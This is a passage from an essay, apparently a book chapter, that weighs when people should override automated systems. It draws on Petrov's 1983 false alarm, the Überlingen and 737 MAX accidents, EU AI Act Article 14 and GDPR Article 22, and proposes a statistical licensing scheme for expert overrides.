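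One night in September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a command center near Moscow when a siren went off. A computer there analyzed satellite data for signs of launches from American missile fields, to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to respond. It now indicated an attack. Petrov was certain that if he reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it," according to an account held by the National Security Archive. WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) reports that after five minutes he recorded a system malfunction instead.

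He was right. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds as a launch, and the program meant to filter out such reflections failed, RFE/RL reports.

Petrov didn't know about the sunlight, but he knew that the system had been rushed into service, and he doubted that the Americans would attack this way. PBH Network's *Meet The Man Who Singlehandedly Prevented Nuclear Armageddon* quotes him as saying that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles." He insisted for the rest of his life that he had relied more on gut feeling than on logic. Petrov inferred the fault from a theory about how wars begin, so his case differs considerably from Meehl's broken leg.

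But he didn't need to be sure of his theory. If wrongly following a machine is 99 times as harmful as wrongly overriding it, overriding is the better choice once the chance of machine error exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. For alarms about very rare events, the chance of error is easily that high. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000, and a new warning system raises one false alarm a year. When an alarm sounds, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that it is false. An officer who applied the 1% threshold would never report an attack on the satellite's evidence alone, and would wait for independent confirmation. Waiting isn't absurd, and the National Security Archive's account also describes an earlier American alarm that radar and satellite reports showed to be false.

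The ratio of 99 to 1 may overstate the case for Petrov's decision, though. He couldn't launch anything himself, and the people above him might also have doubted the alarm. If a false report had only a 1% chance of starting a war, the expected cost of passing it on would be a hundred times smaller, and the break-even rate would rise to about 50%. Overriding would still be right with the odds in the example. But a report from Petrov would not necessarily have led to war. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says only that his decision "may have" prevented one.

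### Two instructions over Lake Constance

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that uses radio replies from nearby aircraft to calculate the time until their closest approach. At that height, it warns the crew about 48 seconds before that point and issues an advisory, usually to climb or descend, about 35 seconds before. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

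*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), says that a single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the display that would have alerted him two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't get through by phone.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
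|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller tells crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS advises a climb as the crew starts to descend | TCAS advises a descent, and the captain complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

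When the Tupolev's TCAS advised a climb, the copilot said, "It says climb." The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The crew had been following the Boeing on their display and could see it outside, but they couldn't judge its height or path in the dark. The controller's radar picture did not yet show the Boeing's descent, though he seemed to have a better view than the crew. He also told them to look to their right for an aircraft that was on their left. The two planes collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

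The Tupolev's crew did not take into account the advisory that the other aircraft had probably received. Editing a forecast doesn't change the weather, but the Tupolev's crew rejected their half of a plan while the Boeing's captain was carrying out the other half. The BFU concluded that a pilot in this position "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give."

Here the catastrophic error was overriding the advisory. Following an unnecessary advisory typically takes an aircraft 300 to 500 feet off its assigned height, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004), whereas rejecting a necessary one can cause a collision. If wrongly overriding is 99 times as harmful as wrongly following, the break-even rate is 99/(99 + 1), or 99%. The controller's instruction gave the crew a reason to doubt TCAS, but nothing close to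 99% certainty that it was wrong.

### Which instruction prevails

The rules in 2002 were contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, said in its operating procedures that nothing should prevent pilots from using "their best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. But since 1997 it had told pilots in its training guidance to follow TCAS if a controller's instruction contradicted it, as ICAO (2002) pointed out in a letter after the accident. German rules let pilots decline an advisory if they could see the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need to move, but never let them do the opposite.

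The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, but it also prohibited any maneuver contrary to an advisory. FlightGlobal reported that both crews followed their own countries' procedures. Given the prohibition, that is too generous to the Tupolev's crew, although the manual could certainly have confused them.

Since November 2003, international rules have required pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller says otherwise, and not to maneuver in the opposite direction. The rules make an exception when following the advisory would endanger the aircraft, and they give priority to warnings about stalling, wind shear and the ground (ICAO, 2003). Seeing the other aircraft no longer justifies disregarding TCAS, because the pilot may be looking at the wrong one.

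ICAO was also responding to a near miss over Japan in January 2001, which the Flight Safety Foundation describes. A controller meant to tell a DC-10 to descend but told a Boeing 747 instead. The 747's captain had begun to descend when TCAS advised a climb. He kept descending because he had already cut the power and feared that climbing would stall the aircraft. The DC-10 was also descending, as its own TCAS had advised. The two planes passed about 135 meters apart, and the 747's sudden movements injured 100 people on board.

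The captain had information about his engines that the advisory system lacked, and his fear of stalling resembles the exception in the later rule. But Japanese investigators calculated that the 747 still had enough speed to gain some height, and that the two aircraft would have passed about 1,600 feet apart if the 747 had followed the advisory and kept climbing. People rarely work out so precisely what would have happened without a particular override.

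ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) bases the stricter rule on how the system works. A controller may unknowingly contradict an advisory, and an aircraft that moves the wrong way may hit one that is moving correctly. That seems a better basis for a rule than the outcomes of two incidents, which cannot show how often pilots' overrides do harm.

### An automatic system with a faulty sensor

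Petrov and the Tupolev's crew could each accept or reject a recommendation, but on the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system called MCAS moved the controls itself. The aviation writer James Albright (2019), in *Lion Air 610*, explains that larger engines made the aircraft unstable in some rare conditions, and that MCAS was meant to counter this by pushing the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and crews didn't know the system existed, according to *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, a summary of the first crash.

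In October 2018, Lion Air engineers replaced this sensor on one of the airline's aircraft, and the new one was misaligned. On the next flight, a stall warning went off and the system repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to findings from the Indonesian accident report, reproduced by AirInsight, the crew noticed the movement, turned off the automatic adjustment with cutout switches and flew on, making the adjustments by hand with a wheel. On October 29, a different crew lost control of the same aircraft after takeoff, and all 189 people on board died. MCAS was also involved in the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX on March 10, 2019, which killed 157 people.

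A former airline pilot interviewed by Fortune (2018) asked why one Lion Air crew had coped and the next had not. Part of the answer may be what they knew. The first crew knew that engineers had just replaced the sensor, which investigators said "may have helped," FlightGlobal reports. The second crew didn't know about the trouble on the previous flight, which was the most useful fact about the aircraft. We can't separate the effects of knowledge, skill and luck by comparing two flights.

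After the first crash, Boeing reminded airlines that pilots already had emergency procedures for such situations. The second crash is evidence that a switch and a written procedure were not enough. Petrov could prevent a report of an attack by declining to make one, but a pilot has to act quickly to override MCAS, because it keeps pushing the nose down while the pilot hesitates.

### What a perfect record proves

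Suppose an expert has faced *n* emergencies and handled all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*. After 100 emergencies without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. After 10,000, it could be as high as 0.03%, or 3 in 10,000. (The approximation doesn't work for very small numbers. After a single success, the exact bound is 95%.)

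The break-even rate determines how long a record the expert needs. If an override is worthwhile at a 1% chance of machine error, the expert can be wrong in up to 99% of overrides without doing net harm. One correct override puts the upper bound on the expert's error rate at 95%, so in principle Petrov's single case would be enough if we hadn't picked him because he was right. If the break-even rate is 99%, the expert can be wrong in only 1% of overrides, and it takes about 300 correct overrides in a row to show that.

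No pilot will have the chance to override 300 advisories. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, only about 12% of participating pilots had received three or more in five years. A pilot who received three every five years would need 500 years to make 300 overrides, even if every advisory called for one.

General experience doesn't substitute for a record of making a particular decision. The two pilots at the Tupolev's controls had 12,070 and 8,500 hours of flying time, but neither had ever received a real TCAS advisory.

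Failures are much more informative than successes. On two of the three 737 MAX flights described above, the crew lost control. If crews failed to cope with this fault only once in 1,000 times, the chance of at least two failures in three flights would be about 3 in a million. So we can reject the idea that crews would almost always cope, unless a great many others had handled the fault without anyone hearing about it.

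### Which overrides become famous

That is a real possibility, because people record some rare events more than others. According to WGBH, Petrov's story became known in the West only after a Soviet general published his memoirs in the 1990s. Petrov then received peace prizes and became the subject of a docudrama. An officer who passes a false alarm to a superior, who then dismisses it, is unlikely to get similar attention.

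Suppose that officers receive 50 false alarms. They stop five themselves and report the other 45, all of which their superiors reject. Someone who had heard only about the five might conclude that peace depends on officers who override the machine, even though reporting the other 45 did no harm. The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because if reporting a false alarm had ever started a nuclear war, few people might be left to write about it. General George Butler, who took over the US Strategic Air Command in 1991, credited the world's survival to "skill, luck and divine intervention," Russia Matters reports. He thought divine intervention had contributed most, but nobody has the data to say how much was skill.

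The best-known overrides in aviation tend to be those that ended badly, because investigators write long reports about crashes. The first Lion Air crew handled the fault successfully, but we know so much about their flight mainly because the aircraft crashed on its next flight.

The best remedy is to count every case, whether or not anything went wrong. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* used European radar data covering nine million flight hours and found that pilots followed only 38% of TCAS advisories. In 58% of cases, they either didn't follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, puts the share who flew in the opposite direction at 34%.

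The TCAS survey, which used pilots' own reports, estimated that they fail to follow about 11% of advisories, a much lower rate than the radar study found. Some of the gap probably comes from pilots who thought they had complied but climbed or descended too gently for the radar study to count it as compliance. FlightGlobal notes that about half of pilots didn't reach the required rate for "climb" and "descend" advisories, even with a generous margin. The most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory was that they could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it.

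Pilots disregard TCAS far more often than airliners collide, so most of these departures must end harmlessly. A pilot who ignores an advisory and lands safely may conclude that his judgment was good, even when the planes would have missed each other whatever he did. The radar study couldn't determine whether the departures made flying less safe, but it identified the habit before it caused another accident.

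Near misses can also show how an accident might happen. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, was preparing its *ACAS Bulletin* (2002) when the aircraft collided over Überlingen. The bulletin describes seven earlier events, including one in which a controller gave an instruction opposite to a TCAS advisory.

### What simulators and drills can establish

Simulators can produce more emergencies in an afternoon than a pilot will meet in a career. They are useful for checking whether crews know a procedure, can find the right switch and respond in time. TCAS, for example, is designed on the assumption that a pilot will begin to respond to an initial advisory within five seconds. The Boeing's crew at Überlingen had practiced this in a simulator, and the captain turned off the autopilot within about two seconds. The Tupolev's crew had passed a course and practiced in a parked aircraft,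 but their airline had no simulator with TCAS, which the BFU considered a disadvantage.

Attributing the different responses entirely to training would be unfair, because only the Tupolev's crew had a controller telling them to do the opposite. A simulator exercise that left out the controller might have made them react faster without preparing them to choose between conflicting instructions.

If crews get through 100 exercises without a failure, the 3/*n* rule puts the upper bound on their failure rate at 3%, but only for emergencies like those in the exercises. Designers can't include a fault they haven't thought of, and pilots can't practice dealing with a system they don't know about, as with MCAS.

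Drills also change what people expect. A pilot in a simulator is waiting for something to go wrong. If every alarm in a missile officer's drills represents a real attack, he will learn to report every alarm, and an examiner who scored officers on following the procedure would have failed Petrov. Including false alarms would help, but if half the alarms in the drills are real, his performance may not carry over to a job in which almost none are. Radiologists likewise found more cancers when half the test scans showed one.

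Simulators are therefore better at exposing weaknesses than at proving reliability. Designers learn much more when several ordinary crews fail to diagnose an unexpected fault than when all the crews succeed, because the failures show that designers can't rely on pilots to catch it.

### Stopping the machine and substituting another action

Petrov prevented a report of an attack, but he didn't order anything in its place. The first Lion Air crew switched off the automatic adjustment and went back to flying by hand. The Tupolev's crew went further and did the opposite of what TCAS advised. The old German rule on TCAS reflected this difference by sometimes letting pilots decline an advisory but never letting them fly against it.

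At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew could probably have avoided the collision just by staying level at 36,000 feet. The Boeing had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below them. The gap might have been smaller, because the Boeing descended faster after TCAS detected that the conflict was continuing. But staying level was safe for one crew only if the other followed the formula. If both had stayed level, they would probably have collided, since their heights differed by only about 50 feet.

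There is a good case for letting people stop or delay an action even if they have no proven record. To stop a machine, they only have to recognize that something is wrong, not work out what to do instead. A mistaken delay can often be corrected when more evidence arrives, but nobody can recall a launched missile. When waiting does little harm and the action is irreversible, the break-even rate is low, so even modest skill is useful.

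The main objection is that stopping isn't always safe. An aircraft can't pause in mid-air, and a country under a real attack may lose the minutes that its warning system was built to provide. Even when each mistaken stop does little harm, the harm can add up. Suppose a machine takes 10,000 actions, one of which is wrong, and that letting it go ahead would do 99 times as much harm as a mistaken stop. An operator who stops 200 actions, including the wrong one, prevents 99 units of harm and causes 199. He has prevented the disaster, but only 0.5% of his stops were right, below the break-even rate of 1%. Letting people stop a machine before they have a proven record therefore suits cases where there is a safe state to return to and they use the power sparingly. Someone should also log every stop to build that record.

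Substituting another action needs stronger evidence, because the new action can itself cause a disaster. A specific fact can be enough, even without a long personal record. For example, a pilot may ignore a TCAS advisory to descend because the ground-proximity warning is sounding, and the rule states in advance that this warning takes priority. A general belief that the controller probably knows better is much weaker evidence.

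Letting someone stop a machine is also different from relying on them to do it. According to AirInsight's findings from the Lion Air report, it was "inappropriate" to rely on trained crews to carry out the emergency procedure from memory. Suppose a sensor fails in a way that requires this procedure once in 100,000 flights. If crews fail to cope once in 1,000 times, there will be one crash in 100 million flights, but if they fail half the time, there will be one in 200,000. A cutout switch, like the stop function that European law will require for some AI systems, may be worth providing even without evidence of how well people will use it. But a manufacturer can't count it as a safeguard until tests show that ordinary crews can recognize the fault and reach the switch in time.

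## European law on human power to override

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, will require certain AI systems to have a stop function and to let people override them. The retailers, courts and hospitals in earlier sections could choose how much discretion to allow, but organizations that use these systems in the EU will have to allow some, whether or not anyone has shown that overrides help.

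### What an overseer must be able to do

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as of July 27, 2026, places the main duty on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it. It can build safeguards into the system, specify others for the deployer (the organization that uses the system), or do both. Oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The article does not list more accurate decisions on average as an aim.

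The article then lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under clause (a), they must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor it well enough to detect faults. The Allegheny screeners could compensate for faulty scores because they also had the families' records. An overseer who sees only the score would have little chance of doing so.

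Under clause (b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe this as requiring the provider to enable awareness of the bias, which is much weaker than requiring the provider to reduce it. The clause covers relying too much on the system, but Article 14 has no warning about overriding it too often, which seems to have been the more harmful mistake for the mid-Atlantic bail judges and for the merchants who vetoed the car-parts retailer's tool.

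Clause (c) is about interpreting the output correctly. For example, an overseer should know whether a score of 18 out of 20 means a 90% chance of harm or only that the case ranks above most others.

Under clause (d), the overseer must be able, "in any particular situation", to decide without the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing goes furthest because it undoes something the system has already done, such as refusing a loan. The clause does not limit overrides to broken-leg cases, so it permits what Bishop and Trout call selective defection.

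A deployer could probably still require a written reason or a second signature for an override, because the Act lets deployers organize oversight within the measures the provider specifies. But a complete ban on overrides would be hard to reconcile with clause (d).

Clause (e) requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it with a button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The safe-state condition addresses the objection that stopping can itself be dangerous. But the article doesn't require more evidence for replacing the system's action with another than for stopping the system.

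### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule therefore lets either of them block an identification but not create one. This makes sense if acting on a false match is worse than missing a true one.

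A second person adds less protection when the two people make the same mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 10 out of 100 false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 1 of the 100. But if 8 of those 10 are lookalikes who would fool anybody, both will confirm at least 8. Requiring a second person also blocks more true matches. If each wrongly rejects 10 out of 100 true matches, independently of the other, they will block 19 between them.

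Under a large exception to the rule, EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

### Which systems, and from when

The duties apply only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so they don't cover a points table that a doctor adds up by hand. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An AI hiring test would usually qualify, but a forecast of shampoo sales would not. A system in one of these areas can avoid the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, but the provider has to document why. Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems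 count as high-risk.

Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aircraft or, since a 2026 amendment, to machinery. The Commission must take account of the Act's requirements when it writes the separate rules for those products.

The amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also delayed the duties. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply to Annex III uses from December 2, 2027, and to Annex I products from August 2, 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. The amendment attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

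Many systems will stay exempt for longer. If a provider puts a model of hiring software on the market before December 2027, employers can keep buying it after that without the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

### Whether the Act produces an override record

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough. The 2026 amendment weakened a separate duty to train staff in the use of AI. Organizations now have to support their staff's learning but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Deployers must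 still choose competent overseers for high-risk systems.

High-risk systems must also log events automatically. The table compares the Act's requirements with the four parts of an override record.

| Part of the record | Closest requirement |
|---|---|
| The system's recommendation | Logs of events relevant to risks and monitoring |
| The person's decision | None stated |
| The person's reason | None stated |
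| The outcome | Reports of serious incidents |

The European Commission's *Article 12* is most specific about remote biometric identification, but even there the log has to identify the people who checked a match and doesn't have to record what each of them decided. Reports of serious incidents, like aviation crash reports, leave out the many ordinary cases needed for comparison.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. Six months may be too short to connect a decision with its result. The Allegheny tool, for example, predicted what would happen to a child over two years.

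Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. Public bodies and some private deployers must assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that this assessment must describe the human oversight measures, but an accurate description doesn't show that the measures work.

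None of these duties requires anyone to compare overrides with outcomes. Suppose overseers at two companies override yes-or-no recommendations, and their overrides are right 40% of the time at one company and 60% at the other. The overrides lower accuracy at the first company and raise it at the second, but both companies have complied if they have trained their overseers and kept their logs.

The best opportunity to close this gap is probably the plan that each provider must write for monitoring its system after release. The European Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by September 2, 2027. The Commission could include the rates, reasons and results of overrides in the template, but providers will not have to use it.

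### When the human decision is only nominal

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organization that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

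Organizations could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023, two courts made that harder. In a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

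These rulings make records of overrides useful as legal evidence. If a bank's staff have followed 9,990 out of 10,000 recommended refusals, the bank will struggle to argue that they decide independently. But the override rate alone is a poor test of independence. The staff might have examined every file and found that the score was nearly always right. If a bank told its staff to reject 5% of recommendations at random, they would seem more independent but make worse decisions. To decide whether a review was real, a court has to look at what the reviewers knew, how long they had and whether they could change the result.

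In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organizations planning their oversight can take cues from the GDPR. But both laws leave open whether human review makes decisions more accurate, because a reviewer can be fully independent and still be wrong most of the time.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies require, such as recognizing which recommendations are wrong. He also argued that the policies make it easier for a government to adopt a faulty or controversial system, by offering assurance that somebody will catch the mistakes. When the system does harm, the agency and the vendor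 can blame the employee who was supposed to oversee it.

An online experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024) supports both parts of this argument. The 292 participants could get help with a prediction task from an algorithm or from an equally accurate person, and chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they were allowed to adjust the recommendations, their preference for the algorithm rose by seven percentage points. But they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, and the power to adjust made the resulting decisions worse. The participants were not trained overseers and may have had little information of their own to add.

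Professionals don't necessarily follow whatever score they see. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two equally accurate models and chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. More than 70% of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking under one model than under the other, yet seeing the more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. This is reassuring about arbitrary differences between models, but officers who ignored the scores, and so exercised no oversight, would have produced the same result.

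Overrides can also threaten the rights that Article 14 is meant to protect. Lee and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky's bail reform in which judges were more likely to override the recommended default and impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all for that decision and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. The AI Act's assessment of fundamental rights comes closest to this, but it doesn't require evidence that the oversight works or democratic approval.

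Agencies would find it hard to meet Green's standard using published research. Even for criminal courts, where researchers have studied risk scores for years, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find only limited evidence on when overrides improve decisions. An agency would usually have to run its own trial, and it can't test oversight properly without letting people use the system. European rules allow providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before release, together with the organizations that plan to use them, and such a trial could record overrides and their results. Green's proposal is therefore demanding but workable for decisions that agencies make often, though not for rare emergencies.

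### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Accountability is a better defense of the legal duty than the claim that people improve the average decision. Someone who loses a benefit or a job can reasonably want a person to answer for the decision, because a formula can't be questioned about it. That is a good reason to put a named official in charge, but only if she has real control. An employee who has 30 seconds per case and a manager who discourages overrides can't fairly be held responsible for the result. Green's worry about misplaced blame applies to her, and the requirement that overseers have authority and support matters more for her than another training course.

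People also have an interest in being heard. A tenant may know that his file contains the debts of another man with the same name, information that neither the formula nor the overseer has. A hearing lets him supply it, but is pointless unless the listener can change the decision. Many people would think he deserves a hearing even if reviewers were no more accurate than the formula overall. This argument supports a right to contest a decision, as in Article 22, much more than it supports letting an overseer override the formula when nobody has complained.

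Some decisions have no single right answer. Admissions officers choose a class that has to meet several competing goals, so a departure from the score may reflect a goal that the score leaves out. A public body should still be able to say which goals its staff may pursue when they depart from the score. Otherwise, the same argument could be used to defend the pattern in Kentucky.

The last reason, protection against malfunction, is the closest to Article 14's stated purpose. It can justify overrides that slightly reduce accuracy in a normal year, as with the Allegheny screeners. This benefit is fairly easy to test, unlike the value of a hearing. A deployer could mix faulty outputs into training exercises, then count how many faulty outputs its overseers catch and how many sound ones they reject. Article 14 allows this test but doesn't expressly require it.

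## Rules for limiting overrides

A company that uses a high-risk AI system in the EU must let its overseers override the system, but it can decide what they have to do before doing so. Most other organizations can also decide who may override and in which cases. Some give everyone the same freedom in every case, as the first car-parts retailer did when it let merchants veto its tool on both old and new products. The alternative is to let experts override only in the kinds of cases where their results have earned them permission.

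### A licensing procedure

The procedure has five steps.

1. Log the formula's recommendation before the expert decides, along with its version number, the facts it used and any later change to those facts. Do this for every case, including those where the expert agrees. Otherwise a nurse who dislikes a triage score could raise the patient's pain rating from 6 to 8, get the score she wanted and appear to have followed the formula.
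2. Before an override takes effect, have the expert write down a reason and the chance that the formula is wrong.
3. Compare the overrides with the outcomes on a date that everyone knew in advance. Count overrides in each direction separately, since their break-even rates can differ. Show the experts their results.
4. Grant, narrow or withdraw permission by a rule that the experts knew from the start.
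5. Test again whenever the formula changes.

Writing down a reason seems to help even before anyone scores the results. In an experiment by Goodwin (2000), people adjusted statistical forecasts of a series that special events sometimes disrupted. Accuracy improved when participants had to record a reason for each change, and also when the statistical forecast stood unless they explicitly asked to change it. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), these requirements reduced harmful changes while preserving useful ones. The extra effort probably matters because a planner with only a vague feeling about a graph may not bother to write a reason, while one who knows about a promotion will.

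The evidence for showing experts their results is weaker. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed 74 studies of people working with AI. People and AI together did somewhat better in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback and losses when they did not. The studies differed in other ways, so feedback may not be the cause. In Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?*, Nigel Harvey advises forecasters to keep records that show whether their past adjustments were too large or too small. Such records could have helped the manufacturers' planners, who tended to raise forecasts too far.

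A new formula can turn an expert's good override record into a bad one. Suppose an expert overrode the old formula 100 times and was right in 60. An improved formula now gives the expert's answer in 40 of those 60 cases, and still gives the right answer in the 40 cases where the expert was wrong. The two now disagree in only 60 of the 100 cases, and the expert is right in 20 of them, or 33%. An organization can run this check on old cases as soon as it has the new formula. The check doesn't measure how well the expert would catch mistakes that only the new formula makes, so the expert still needs a new record.

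Newcomers have no record of overrides. If the decision doesn't affect the outcome, they can log the overrides they would have made while the formula's answer is still used. People may take less care when nothing depends on their answer, so a good practice record is better grounds for a short trial than for a full license. Using an emergency stop shouldn't require a license, since hardly anyone could build up a record of using one.

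### What to restrict

A license can limit overrides in several ways, and experts can get around most of them.

| Limit overrides by | Case that supports it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Bail judges who did well in their earlier cases tended to do well in later ones | Luck looks like skill, or colleagues pass doubtful cases to whoever has a license |
| Type of case | Merchants raised profit on new products and lowered it on old ones | Staff relabel an old product as new |
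| Reason | Loan evaluators did well when they overrode contradictory recommendations | Staff learn which reason always gets through |
| Confidence | People who gave longer odds about causes of death were right more often | Experts claim more confidence once it buys permission |
| Minimum size | Demand planners' small changes achieved little | Staff enlarge a change so that it qualifies |
| Maximum size | People accepted an imperfect formula more readily if they could adjust it slightly | The cap stops a planner who knows that a promotion will double sales |
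| Number | Hiring managers who made more exceptions got worse results | Staff use up their allowance at the end of the year, or run out while the formula is faulty |

The loan evaluators took part in a field experiment by Wang and colleagues, which the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes. Evaluators and an algorithm together did better than either alone in all four versions of the experiment. The gain was largest when evaluators treated inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a sign that it was wrong. A second person can check for an inconsistency, just as they can check for the broken leg in Meehl's example, so this kind of reason is harder to fake than a bad feeling about an applicant.

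Setting a minimum size for demand planners' overrides can make forecasts less accurate. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) tested this rule in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*. Participants received forecasts for products that sometimes had promotions. One group could not make small changes, another was advised to adjust only during promotions, and a third had neither the ban nor the advice. The ban reduced unnecessary changes, but it also discouraged some good ones and encouraged others that were too large, so accuracy fell. Participants often ignored the advice, and it didn't improve accuracy either.

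Enlarging a change can be rational under such a ban. If a planner expects sales to be 6% above the forecast but can only change it by 10% or more, raising it by 10% leaves an error of about 4%, while keeping the original forecast leaves about 6%.

Limits based on confidence need a penalty for exaggeration, and the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a person's stated probabilities, provides one. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that the formula is wrong. If she is right and says 60%, her score will average 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she says 90% to get permission to override, it will worsen to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. An organization that withdraws permission from people with poor scores therefore gives her a reason to be honest, but only if she makes enough overrides for the difference to show.

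### How much evidence a license needs

Let *b* be the break-even rate and *r* the share of overrides that an expert really gets right. Suppose the organization wants no more than a 5% chance of licensing someone who only breaks even, and an 80% chance of licensing the skilled expert. The number of overrides it needs to see is about

*n* = [(1.645√(*b*(1 − *b*)) + 0.842√(*r*(1 − *r*))) / (*r* − *b*)]².

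The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.842 from the 80% target. If *b* is 50% and *r* is 60%, the expression in brackets is (0.8225 + 0.4125)/0.1 = 12.35. Its square is 152.5, so the organization needs 153 overrides. To pass, the expert has to be right in about 87 of them, or 57%.

An expert who overrides in 18% of cases, as the mid-Atlantic bail judges did, would have to decide about 850 cases to make 153 overrides. That would take the average judge there almost five years, even if every outcome were visible. The number of overrides needed falls to 37 for an expert who is right 70% of the time and rises to about 620 for one who is right 55% of the time.

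Few people will make 620 overrides, but a group can. If 60 experts each make 11 overrides for the same reason, the organization has 660 to judge that reason by. It can therefore license a reason or a type of case much sooner than it can license a person. The 660 overrides provide slightly less evidence than independent ones would, because colleagues who trained together may share the same mistaken belief.

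Testing many people also lets some pass by luck. Among 60 experts who are all right exactly half the time, about three will pass a test with a 5% error rate. Their overrides do no net harm if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but their employer may believe these three are skilled and ask them to train the others. If the employer tests everyone five times on fresh overrides and gives a permanent license to anyone who passes once, nearly 14 of the 60 will get one. Licenses should therefore expire, and renewal should depend on recent overrides.

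The test is better at keeping out harmful experts than at recognizing good ones. An expert who is right in 45% of overrides has about a 0.2% chance of passing, while one who is right in 60% has a 20% chance of failing.

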